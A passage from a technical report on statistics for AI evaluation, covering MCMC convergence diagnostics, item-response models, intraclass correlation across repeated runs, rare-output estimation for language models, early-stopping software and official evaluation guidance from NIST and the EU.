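| ARC-Challenge | 374 | 607 | 1.008 |
| ARC-Challenge, without ratings of a judge's own model family | 411 | 710 | 1.007 |
| MMLU-Pro | 578 | 942 | 1.003 |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 1,460 | 1.003 |
| TruthfulQA, with GPT-4o as a fifth judge | 8,372 | 5,913 | 1.000 |

Every R-hat passes, but the bulk-ESS for ARC-Challenge is 374, just short of 400. The shortfall hardly affects the estimate, because the Monte Carlo error in the mean is 5.2% of the posterior standard deviation instead of 5%. The half-chains average 47 effective draws each, slightly fewer than Vehtari and colleagues want before they rely on R-hat. About 7% more draws would probably have met the target.

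Guerra and colleagues report tail-ESS because their conclusions depend on whether an interval lies entirely above or below zero. At a tail-ESS of 607, an interval limit has an error of about 11% of the posterior standard deviation. The estimate closest to zero on ARC-Challenge is −0.18, for Llama-3.1-8B. If its posterior standard deviation is about 0.03, as it is for the same judge on TruthfulQA, the estimate is about five standard deviations from zero, too far for an error of that size to change its sign. A reader can therefore accept the conclusion despite the failed check.

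Under the HiBayES rule, these analyses would need an ESS of 2,000, and only the one with GPT-4o would pass. Its bulk-ESS is higher than its 8,000 draws. That analysis had less data and a higher limit on the sampler's steps between draws, both of which may have helped.

The table covers only γ, although the statistical model includes thousands of other parameters, such as the quality of each answer, and Kruschke asks for the ESS of every one. Problems with those parameters would often show up in γ too, but not always. The table also omits the separate analysis that added GPT-5.4-mini, even though the paper reports γ from that analysis.

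### Mirror-image peaks in item-response models

Item-response models show what R-hat can catch. They give each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The log-odds of a correct answer are:

a × (θ − b)

If we reverse the sign of every a, θ and b, the product stays the same. A solution in which high θ means high ability therefore fits the data exactly as well as one in which it means low ability. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025), which applies such models to legislators' votes, calls this sign-flip invariance. With priors that are symmetric around zero, the posterior has two equal, mirror-image peaks.

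A chain usually finds one peak and stays there. If two chains settle on each of the two peaks, averaging all their draws puts every AI model's ability near zero, and the ranking disappears. Each chain looks fine on its own, but together they give a rank-normalised R-hat of about 1.7. The ESS also falls to about two, however many draws the analyst takes, because the formula of Vehtari and colleagues gives a value close to the number of peaks found when chains settle on separate peaks.

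The check can still fail by chance. If each of four chains is equally likely to reach either peak, all four reach the same one in an eighth of cases. R-hat is then close to 1, and the abilities are either all correct or all reversed. With two chains, this happens half the time, and a single chain can never reveal the problem.

Analysts can remove the second peak by fixing the direction of the scale:

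- *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives discrimination a prior that allows only positive values. It also starts its four chains from different points to test whether they agree.
- *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) sets the sign of each questionnaire item's discrimination in advance, so that reverse-worded items count in the opposite direction.
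- *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) lets the chains choose a direction, then flips the draws afterwards to give one chosen respondent the intended sign.

Requiring every discrimination to be positive can hide benchmark items with wrong answer keys. Stronger models may fail such an item more often than weaker ones, so its true discrimination is negative, which the prior rules out. Fixing the sign of a single AI model's ability avoids this problem, but the analyst must then compute R-hat after flipping the draws.

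Analysts can identify an exact symmetry like this one mathematically before fitting the model, but subtler problems may appear only afterwards. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (2019) notes that analysts can usually check whether a Bayesian item-response model has a sensible posterior only empirically, by seeing whether the algorithm converges to one.

### Divergent transitions

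R-hat can also miss a fault that all the chains share, and hierarchical models often cause such faults. In the model with item effects ηᵢ and spread σ, a small σ forces all the item effects close to zero, so the posterior is shaped like a funnel, wide where σ is large and very narrow where σ is small.

HiBayES and the judge audit both use the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS). NUTS produces each draw by treating the current values as the position of a particle, giving the particle a random push and following its path in small steps. Steps that suit the wide part of the funnel are too long for the narrow part, where the calculated path can stray far from the true one. The software records this as a *divergent transition*. Several of these in one region suggest that the chains are not exploring it properly.

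Vehtari and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a dataset on the effects of coaching in eight schools. With 1,000 draws per chain, the bulk-ESS for the spread between schools was 67 and the tail-ESS was 82, low enough for the usual checks to detect the failure. They then took 400,000 draws per chain, discarded the first half and kept every 200th draw from the rest. R-hat and the ESS no longer showed a problem, but the posterior mean was still more than three standard deviations away from the estimate given by a better-behaved version of the model. R-hat stayed low because all four chains had failed in a similar way to explore the narrow part of the posterior. Discarding most of the draws had also removed the signs of chains getting stuck. The divergent transitions and the rank plots still revealed the fault.

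In an AI evaluation, chains that miss small values of σ would overstate how much items differ in difficulty. This would tend to make the interval for generalized accuracy too wide.

The usual remedy is to write each item effect as ηᵢ = σzᵢ, where zᵢ has a standard normal prior. The statistical model is the same, but the sampler now works with σ and zᵢ, whose joint prior has no funnel. In the eight-schools example, this *non-centred* version had no divergences, and every parameter met the targets for R-hat and ESS. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for complex models, and Guerra and colleagues found it necessary for theirs.

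Only NUTS and related samplers produce divergence warnings. Vehtari and colleagues also fitted the original eight-schools model with Gibbs sampling, which updates parameters in turn. When they increased the draws per chain from 1,000 to 10,000, R-hat fell from 1.08 to 1.01 and the bulk-ESS rose from 59 to 677. The chains moved slowly but could reach the narrow region, so taking more draws solved the problem.

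### A wrong model with good diagnostics

Chains can also explore a misleading posterior perfectly. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tries to estimate the share of an AI system's answers that satisfy users, based on the few users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Dissatisfied users click more often, so the share of clicks that are thumbs-up underestimates satisfaction.

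They simulated this with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored every answer. Counting scores of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory made the true share 0.625. In the main simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied users to leave feedback, depending on the topic, and only 0.262 of the feedback was positive. Morandi and Viswanathan then fitted five Bayesian models with NUTS:

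| Statistical model | Smallest bulk-ESS | Estimated share | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6,485 | 0.364 | 0.331 to 0.395 |
| Enhanced | 3,301 | 0.847 | 0.832 to 0.860 |
| Corrected-Global | 1,011 | 0.371 | 0.187 to 0.586 |
| Hierarchical-Informed | 606 | 0.548 | 0.376 to 0.720 |
| Hierarchical-Sentiment | 405 | 0.300 | 0.140 to 0.527 |

The largest R-hat was 1.010. All five computations met the usual standards or came within rounding error of them, but only the Hierarchical-Informed interval contained the true share. The Basic model had the highest ESS and missed the true share by 26 percentage points. When Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times with new random feedback, none of the Basic model's intervals contained the true share.

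The models fail because the data don't determine the share of good answers. For each topic, the analyst observes two counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but there are three unknowns: the share of good answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Suppose 1,000 answers receive 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. We would expect these counts if 40% of the answers are good and all users respond 10% of the time, but also if 80% are good, satisfied users respond 5% of the time and dissatisfied users respond 30% of the time.

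The Basic model assumes equal response rates and therefore estimates the wrong quantity precisely. Its posterior is narrow and simple, so the chains explore it easily. The Hierarchical-Sentiment model lets the rates differ, but weak priors largely determine its estimates of them. Its interval is much wider but still too low.

Hierarchical-Informed has the same structure as Hierarchical-Sentiment but stronger priors on user behaviour. It assumes that roughly 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so. Changing these priors moved the estimate from 0.300 to 0.548, so a sensitivity analysis would have exposed the problem that R-hat and the ESS did not reveal. The simulation also favoured the informed model, since it drew satisfied users' response rates uniformly from 2% to 12%, which gives an average of exactly 7%. The estimate would be worse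 if an operator guessed these rates less accurately.

The informed model's diagnostics were worse. The main analysis had 15 divergent transitions in 8,000 draws. Of the 50 repeats, which used shorter chains, 15 had at least one divergence, and the highest R-hat for the estimated share was 1.118. Yet all 50 intervals contained the true share. In this study, the informed model was far more useful than the one with excellent chains, although its divergences would still be worth fixing.

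In their methods section, Morandi and Viswanathan require a bulk-ESS above 400 *per chain*. If the figures in the table are totals for four chains, as is usual, Hierarchical-Sentiment has only about 100 per chain and doesn't meet this requirement.

### Checks against data and known answers

A *posterior predictive check* tests whether a statistical model could have produced the observed data. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a new set of results from each, and compares the simulations with the real results. For the GAIA agent tasks, the plain binomial model would probably simulate too many intermediate success rates. R-hat would not reveal this misfit. Luettgau and colleagues list posterior predictive checks among their convergence criteria but do not carry them out in the paper. The term "convergence criteria" is slightly misleading here, since the chains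 can converge even when the model fits badly.

In the feedback study, a check of this kind would probably have flagged the Enhanced model, which assumes the same response rates for every topic and scored 86 points worse than the Basic model at predicting left-out data. The check cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same data, so it would not have flagged the Basic model, which reproduces the feedback counts well and predicted left-out data almost as well as the informed model.

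An evaluator needs outside information in such cases. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest comparing the estimate with a small set of answers that people have labelled. Guerra and colleagues ran a similar test, asking four AI judges to rate answers already known to be right or wrong. The judges gave a rating of 4 or 5 to only 73.3% of the correct answers when they had no reference answer, but to 97.5% when they had one. With the reference, the gap between the average ratings of right and wrong answers widened from 1.59 to 3.30 points. Since the judges rated the experiment's answers without a reference, their scores are a weaker measure of quality than a reader might assume from the good chain diagnostics.

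*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses a simple item-response model, which assumes that the same items are harder for all AI models. This assumption can be checked before fitting. The paper counts how often the responses violate it, with models solving a harder item more often than an easier one, and treats a rate above 0.3 as a warning. It reports R-hat, bulk-ESS and divergent transitions separately, as checks on the computation.

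### Methods without chains

MCMC can be slow, so some evaluators use approximations that produce no chains. *Variational inference* searches a simple family of distributions, such as normal curves, for the member closest to the posterior. *Maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimation finds only the highest point of the posterior. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted item-response models to 53 sets of benchmark results, using variational inference for the simplest model and MAP for two more complex ones. With either method, as with a posterior that has an exact formula, there is no R-hat or chain ESS to report.

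Unlike an exact formula, variational inference and MAP estimation can give wrong results. Variational inference often makes the posterior too narrow, and a MAP estimate comes with no interval. Either method's search can also stop at a minor peak. An evaluator can start the search from several points, compare a few results with MCMC, and test on simulated data whether the intervals contain the true values.

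*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) shows why such tests matter. It uses a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal curve around a peak of the posterior, to measure uncertainty in item-response results for language models. Validation showed that the approximation failed when it covered both item difficulty and discrimination. The model multiplies the two, which inflated the variance beyond what a normal curve could represent. Fixing discrimination at its best estimate and measuring uncertainty only in difficulty solved the calibration problem. The resulting intervals leave out uncertainty about discrimination, so anyone reporting them should say so.

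## How repeated evaluation runs differ from Markov chains

If an evaluator runs a model on the same benchmark four times, MCMC software will accept the four lists of results as chains and compute an R-hat and an effective sample size. Neither number means what it does for real chains, because evaluation results aren't generated the way posterior draws are.

### Chains and runs compared

| | Draws in a Markov chain | Results in an evaluation run |
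|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | The posterior, which the draws approach in the long run | The model's own behaviour on the items, sampled from the first attempt |
| Starting point | Values the analyst picks, preferably far apart | The item's prompt, the same for every attempt |
| Warm-up | The analyst discards the early draws | None, as the first answer is as valid as the last |
| Dependence | Each draw depends on the one before | Attempts at one item share its difficulty, whatever their order |
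| Cost of one more | Computing time | A new answer from the model, plus grading |
| "Converged" | The draws no longer depend on the starting point | No equivalent |

R-hat is informative largely because the chains start from different points. Vehtari and colleagues advise analysts to scatter these points widely, so that the chains disagree until the influence of the starting points has faded. Repeated evaluation runs send the same prompts to the same model from the beginning, so they would agree even if the prompts were badly worded or the answer key was wrong.

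Every running average of pass/fail results eventually settles down, since the thousandth result can move it by at most 0.1 percentage points. People sometimes say that a score has converged when this happens, even though it would happen with any score.

An extra evaluation result costs far more than an extra draw from a Markov chain. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five attempts per item, which takes a million calls to a single model. In some agent benchmarks, one task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. The amount of evidence this money buys depends on how closely repeated attempts resemble each other.

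### Data effective sample size

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC), written ρ, measures that resemblance. It is the share of the total variance that lies between items:

ρ = B/(B + W)

As before, B is the variance of the pass rates between items and W is the average variance between attempts at the same item. If ρ is 0, all items are equally hard for the model. If ρ is 1, the model either always passes an item or always fails it, so a second attempt at it adds no information.

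For n items with K attempts each, dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the data ESS:

data ESS = nK/(1 + ρ(K − 1))

With 200 items, 10 attempts per item and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 2,000 results are worth about 364 independent ones. More attempts would barely help:

| Attempts per item | Results | Data ESS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 267 |
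| 4 | 800 | 320 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 364 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 392 |

Repeated attempts at the same items cannot raise the data ESS above n/ρ, which is 400 here. An evaluator could also reach 400 with one attempt at each of 400 items.

These figures apply to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, where item difficulty causes no error, the same 2,000 results are equivalent to nK/(1 − ρ) = 4,000 independent ones. Anyone reporting a data ESS should therefore specify which accuracy it refers to.

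A chain ESS of 4,000 gives no information about any of this. In one of Pilditch's comparisons, the chain ESS is above 4,600 and there are 54 items.

The chain ESS formula can reproduce the data ESS only if the results are in the right order. If the evaluator lists the 2,000 results item by item, with the ten attempts at each item side by side, neighbouring results are correlated and the correlations in the formula add up to 2.25. The denominator is then 1 + 2 × 2.25 = 5.5, which gives an ESS of 364 again. If the evaluator instead enters the ten runs as ten chains, with the items in random order, attempts at the same item are in different chains. The software then finds no correlation within any chain and returns an ESS of about 2,000 for the same data.

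*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found ICCs from 0.304 to 0.774 across models on the GAIA agent tasks, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether models can find and combine facts from several documents. At an ICC of 0.774, unlimited attempts at a task give only as much information as 1.3 independent results, compared with 3.3 at an ICC of 0.304.

In 2026, engineers at the job-search company Indeed estimated ICCs for a paired comparison. They asked small models questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and analysed the difference in correctness. On mathematics questions, the ICC of that difference was 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.02 for Qwen 3 8B. Making five attempts per question instead of one narrowed the interval by 3% for Gemma and by 54% for Qwen. An evaluator can't know in advance how much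 extra attempts will help, so the engineers sensibly suggest trying a few per item on a pilot set first.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends reporting the ICC alongside accuracy, which would let readers calculate the data ESS. It also argues that developers replacing an agent should trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too. This rule can reject a real improvement. Suppose the old agent always passes half the items and always fails the rest, so its ICC is 1. A new agent that passes every item 95% of the time is clearly better, but its ICC is 0 because no item is harder than any other. As Indeed's engineers point out, the ICC is a ratio of variances and does not measure consistency directly.

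Evaluators also use ICCs for a different purpose, where a high value is good. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates how much of the variance in scores comes from differences between agent configurations and how much from repeating the same configuration. The reliability of an average over n attempts is

n × ICC/(1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 4 attempts per configuration if the ICC is 0.5, and 16 if it is 0.2. A high ICC between configurations means the evaluation separates them well, while a high ICC between items means repeated attempts are redundant. An ICC is therefore ambiguous unless the report names the groups.

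### R-hat applied to evaluation runs

Suppose an evaluator gives a model four runs, each with 200 fresh items from the same population, and the scores are 60%, 62%, 64% and 70%. The standard way to test whether such scores differ by more than chance is an analysis of variance, which computes

F = N × (variance of the run scores)/(average variance within runs)

where N is the number of items per run. F is around 1 when the runs differ only by chance. Without the step that splits each chain in half, R-hat depends only on F and N:

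R-hat² = 1 + (F − 1)/N

Here F is 1.62 and R-hat is 1.0016, well below the limit of 1.01, despite the ten-point spread between the lowest and highest scores. For 200 items per run, that verdict happens to be defensible, because the F test gives a p-value of 0.18. But R-hat hardly changes when the same four scores come from longer runs:

| Items per run | F | p-value | R-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.18 | 1.0016 |
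| 1,000 | 8.1 | 0.00002 | 1.0036 |
| 10,000 | 81.5 | Below 10⁻⁵⁰ | 1.0040 |

With 10,000 items per run, something has almost certainly changed between runs, and R-hat still passes.

R-hat fails for repeated evaluation runs because it compares the differences between runs with the spread of individual results. Pass/fail results with an average of 64% have a standard deviation of 48 percentage points, so R-hat stays below 1.01 until the run scores have a standard deviation of about 7 points, however many items each run contains. The comparison makes sense for Markov chains because the spread of individual draws is the posterior uncertainty, and differences between chains that are small relative to that uncertainty hardly affect the conclusions. In an evaluation, the spread of individual passes and failures does not measure the uncertainty in the score.

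Short runs have the opposite problem of false alarms. With 20 items in each of four runs, R-hat exceeds 1.01 whenever F exceeds 1.4, which happens by chance about a quarter of the time.

Splitting the runs in half creates another false alarm. If a benchmark lists its easy items first, and the model passes 90% of the first hundred and 40% of the second hundred in every run, split R-hat is about 1.19. In MCMC that would indicate a serious failure, but here nothing is wrong with the evaluation. Shuffling the items would remove the warning. Rank-normalising and folding would not, because pass/fail results have only two values and both operations leave R-hat unchanged.

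The F test is a better check when each run uses fresh items. When the runs repeat the same items, the evaluator should compare the results item by item. Suppose the four scores came from the same 200 items, with an ICC of 0.5. Item difficulty then affects all the runs equally and can't explain the differences between their scores. Removing it halves the variance in the denominator, so F doubles to about 3.2 and the p-value falls to about 0.02. For pass/fail results, the evaluator can use Cochran's Q test to make this comparison.

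Neither test measures how large the differences between runs are. The evaluator can estimate the variance between runs by taking the observed variance of the run scores and subtracting the part explained by the choice of items. In the example with fresh items, the estimated standard deviation between runs is 2.7 points, but its 95% confidence interval extends from zero to about 16 points because four runs provide very little information about how much runs vary.

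### When the order of attempts matters

The calculations so far assume that the results would carry the same information in any order, a property called *exchangeability*. Some evaluations violate it.

The model may change during the test. Indeed's engineers assume that repeated attempts don't influence each other through caching or through services that remember earlier requests. They also note that hardware and the grouping of requests can change an answer even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. They used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various hosting companies, and did not fix the host, so their run-to-run variation includes differences between hosts. If the host changes halfway through an evaluation, all later results shift together, and more attempts on the new host won't average the shift away. If the service caches an answer and keeps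 returning it, ten attempts at an item are copies of one attempt, and the model looks perfectly consistent.

Such changes are hard to detect in a single run. The difference between the average of the first hundred results and that of the second hundred has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, so a drop of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. It is better to repeat a fixed set of items at the start and end of the evaluation, compare each item's two results, and record the model version and host with every result.

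Agents with memory are more like Markov chains. If an agent keeps notes from one task to the next, its performance on the fiftieth task depends on the previous 49. Its pass rate might rise from 50% to 70% over the test, so the average of 60% would be too high for a new agent and too low for an experienced one. It therefore makes sense to check whether performance has levelled off and whether it depends on the starting point, which the evaluator can do by restarting the agent several times with empty memory and a different task order. Each restart then counts as one independent unit, however many tasks it includes.

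Adaptive tests choose each item based on earlier answers, usually to match the difficulty to the model's apparent ability. This can greatly reduce the number of items needed, but it makes the plain average meaningless as a measure of ability, because a strong model gets harder items and may have about the same pass rate as a weak one. The evaluator needs an item-response model to recover the difference in ability. Pilditch names adaptive item selection and changes in the model during the test as violations that could invalidate a decision to stop early.

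Evaluators also revise prompts after seeing results. In Indeed's tests on a pilot sample of mathematics questions, a clearer prompt raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points overall and by about 15 points for Llama 3 8B. Results from before and after such a change come from different systems, so the evaluator should discard the earlier ones. This is the closest equivalent in evaluation to discarding a Markov chain's warm-up draws. The evaluator should also discard the items used for tuning, because the prompt was chosen partly for its success on them.

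### Markov chains that sample model outputs

In one line of research, on outputs too rare for ordinary testing to find, the Markov chain does produce the evaluation data. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate the probability that small language models would rank a particular token first when given a random input. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could call the model only 65,536 times per estimate, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens. To check the estimates, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight types of text.

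One of their methods used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the propose-and-accept procedure in the three-value example at the start. The chain moves through possible inputs:

1. Start with some input and pick a random position in it.
2. Use the model's gradients to propose a replacement token there that is likely to favour the target output.
3. Accept or reject the change by a rule that makes the chain spend more time on inputs that favour the target.
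4. Discard the early inputs, then weight the rest to correct for the chain's preference.

Each input here differs from the previous one by at most one token, the starting point matters, and the chain can get stuck among inputs of one type. R-hat and the chain ESS therefore apply in their ordinary sense. The two layers of sampling also merge, because the model must process an input for every draw. A low chain ESS means the evaluator has little evidence about the model, and running the chain longer provides more.

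The chain method did better on the larger models, and a simpler method that drew each input token independently did better on the smaller ones. Both beat a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activations. But the largest model had only four layers, and each rare event was a single token, which a developer could easily block.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, extended the approach to whole responses. Their chain cuts the current response at a chosen point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. To study unusually hard-to-read text from a model that writes children's stories, they ran several chains that favoured such text to different degrees, then combined them into one probability estimate. Successive responses often share their opening words, so thousands of responses may be equivalent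 to far fewer independent ones.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, revisited Wu and Hilton's benchmark and found that both input-searching methods often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the activation-based method, and without the adjustment, the corrected method had lower average error than either input-searching method.

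Their own method moves 2,000 points through the model's activation space in stages. Each stage keeps roughly the 40% of points closest to producing the target token, copies them to restore the original number, and uses MCMC to spread the copies out. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage gives the probability. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages. The sampler adjusts its step size during the first 126 of the 900 steps in each stage and then fixes it, much as an evaluator should fix the prompt before the test whose results are reported.

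The chains mixed well, with about 9 to 13 steps equivalent to one independent draw in the runs shown. Five repeated estimates for the same token typically agreed to within a factor of about 1.3. Yet some estimates were more than a thousand times too low. Parulekar and Liu traced these errors mainly to the distribution they had assumed for the activations. In a test with 12 tokens on hexadecimal text, 11 estimates were at least a thousand times too low under a normal distribution, one under their default distribution with heavier tails, and none under a distribution with still heavier tails. An evaluator who relied on mixing and agreement between repeats would have accepted the wrong estimates.

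Some methods for estimating the probability of rare events don't need a Markov chain. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. It samples answers from a second model and weights each by how much more or less likely the original model is to produce it. As with the importance sampling described earlier, R-hat doesn't apply, and the evaluator should instead check whether a few answers have most of the total weight.

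### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

In an ordinary evaluation, collecting results until the credible interval is narrow enough is the counterpart of running a chain for longer. Pilditch's software package optstop automates this. The evaluator sets a maximum width and divides the evaluation into groups, such as one model on one benchmark. At regular intervals, optstop fits a hierarchical model by MCMC and ends testing for any group whose 97% HDI is narrower than the maximum. It can also stop repeating individual items. A fallback rule ends testing if the interval has almost stopped shrinking, even if it is still wider than the maximum, so a report should give both the final width and the maximum.

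Repeatedly checking the results doesn't invalidate a Bayesian interval, because the posterior depends on the data and the prior, not on why the evaluator stopped. Pilditch relies on this *stopping rule principle*, but notes that it doesn't strictly cover his method for individual items, which uses a prior that depends on the data. The principle also doesn't guarantee coverage across repeated studies. Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is relatively safe in this respect, because the interval can narrow around a good or a bad result. By contrast, a developer who kept testing until the interval fell below a danger threshold would give the model many chances to look safe by luck.

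Pilditch tested optstop on nine evaluations: three with pass/fail scores, three with grades from 0 to 10 and three with continuous scores. Within each type, the scores were low, medium or high. He planned ten attempts at each of 200 items (198 in one evaluation), with a maximum width of 0.05. He ran all the attempts and recorded where optstop would have stopped, so he could compare the early and final scores from the same data.

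The package would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts. The early scores differed from the final ones by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. Savings were largest for continuous scores, at 95% on average, because each one carries more information than a pass or a failure. Planning ten attempts per item also made the savings much larger than they would be with one. In the earlier example with an ICC of 0.5, cutting ten attempts to four removes 60% of the attempts but lowers the data ESS only from 364 to 320.

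Pilditch also ran an equivalence test, with limits of ±0.02 for most scores. The early and full results were equivalent in six evaluations, and the test was inconclusive in three. Pooling all nine gave an average difference of 0.0003, with a 97% HDI from −0.002 to 0.003. But the test compares only items that the model had attempted before the stopping point, 54 of 200 in one case, so it can't detect an error caused by skipping the others. The small differences between overall scores are better evidence about that error, and so are the replays in which he shuffled the items 15 times per evaluation. For pass/fail and continuous scores, the early interval contained the full-run estimate in all 90 replays.

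Optstop fits its statistical model by MCMC, so R-hat and the chain ESS are useful checks on the fit. Pilditch chose between two hierarchical models partly on this basis. The two models gave almost identical estimates, but the chain ESS of one fell as low as 7. He also reports a ranking analysis in which 7,982 of 8,000 draws were divergent, R-hat reached 1.14 and the bulk-ESS fell to 23, and warns readers not to rely on its estimates. These checks matter more with an automatic stopping rule, because a bad fit could end a test too soon.

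A more serious problem is that the package averages the pass rates of the items attempted so far, so its interval leaves out the variation from sampling new items. In Pilditch's simulations with pass/fail scores, only about 80% of the 94% intervals contained the true population average. The missing variation contributed as much variance as the attempts did, which makes the intervals too narrow by a factor of √2 and lowers their expected coverage to 82%, close to what he found. This is a simpler explanation than Pilditch's, which attributes the gap to small samples and to the indirect way the model estimates the population average.

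The package therefore stops once it has measured benchmark accuracy precisely, even though generalized accuracy may still be very uncertain. For a score near 50%, a 97% interval with a width of 0.05 requires a data ESS of about 1,900. With 200 items and an ICC of 0.5, the data ESS can't exceed 400, so no number of attempts would narrow the interval for generalized accuracy to that width.

Stopping early is riskiest when the model almost never succeeds, because a run of failures quickly produces a narrow interval. With a flat prior and a single pass rate, the 97% HDI is narrower than 0.05 after 68 straight failures. A model with a pass rate of 1% would fail that many times in a row about half the time. When estimated performance is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the maximum allowed width. Under the same assumptions, the multiplied width would fall below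 0.05 only after 348 straight failures, and a model with a 1% pass rate has only a 3% chance of failing that many times in a row.

Pilditch tested this safeguard on simulated data in which 0.65% of the attempts succeeded. Without it, the evaluation stopped after 120 attempts with an estimate of 2.7%, whereas the safeguard kept it running to 910 attempts, when the estimate was 0.8%. However, he had set the safeguard to switch on below 10%. The package's default is 1%, so an evaluator who kept it might have stopped at 2.7% after 120 attempts anyway. For a dangerous capability, it would be safer to raise the threshold or fix a minimum number of attempts in advance.

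## What evaluation reports and official guidance contain now

Official guidance on AI evaluation now calls for a measure of uncertainty with each result, but evaluators can mostly choose which one. Common statistical software outputs R-hat and the chain ESS, though authors do not always include them in the report.

### Official guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Best Practice* calls for evaluators to report results with appropriate measures of uncertainty, "such as standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals". It does not call for convergence checks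 and never mentions R-hat or the chain ESS, although its bibliography lists the HiBayES paper, which covers both.

The three options can give very different impressions of a small test, and some of the network's other advice makes tests smaller. To stop evaluators from tuning prompts on the items they report, the network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result. It adds that these percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more. On a 100-item benchmark, the split might leave 25 items for the final result. At a score of 50%, the 95% interval would then be about ±20 percentage points, instead of ±10 with all 100 items. If the model failed all 25, two methods on the network's list would give very different pictures of the uncertainty, since the standard error would be zero while a flat prior would give an HDI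 of 0 to 11%.

The guidance covers automated tests of capability. It excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, most questions specific to AI agents, and *uplift* studies, which measure how much AI helps people do something. Many safety evaluations are of these excluded types.

In the United States, NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026. NIST invited comments until 31 March and presented the practices as voluntary in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. The international network built on this draft and was still citing the initial version in July.

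Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, describes the draft's statistical advice. NIST separates variation in the model's responses from variation due to the hypothetical sampling of items, the same split as between W and B in the formulas for generalized accuracy. NIST also suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results as well as totals. With those results, a reader could calculate any of the intervals discussed so far, or fit a hierarchical model with a different prior and check its chains.

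The Princeton researchers want NIST to also ask for the variation between runs on each task, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. These additions all concern the tested model's behaviour rather than the computation behind an interval, even though NIST favours hierarchical models in separate work.

NIST has since turned to uplift studies. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a consultation on another draft, with comments due by 22 February. ("SI" apparently stands for superintelligence.)

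The European Union's code of practice helps providers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance in other ways, and that the European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories accept that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art.

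Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the international network notes in its own guidance. Internal validity means that the result is not an artefact of how the evaluator ran the test, and external validity means that it carries over to real conditions. These general requirements do not mention intervals or diagnostics, but they arguably imply convergence checks for any evaluator who uses MCMC, because another analyst might not be able to reproduce an interval from chains that had not converged.

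The appendix also requires providers to bring out a model's full abilities, for example by giving it more computing time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares AI companies on this requirement, mentions evaluations that report Pass@5 (Pass@k with five attempts). A Pass@5 figure needs its own interval. After 20 failures at one task, the flat prior put 95% of the probability on pass rates below 13%. At a pass rate of 13%, a model would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 51% of the time, so the same data are much less reassuring when the threat involves repeated attempts.

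### A trial of AI assistance in biology

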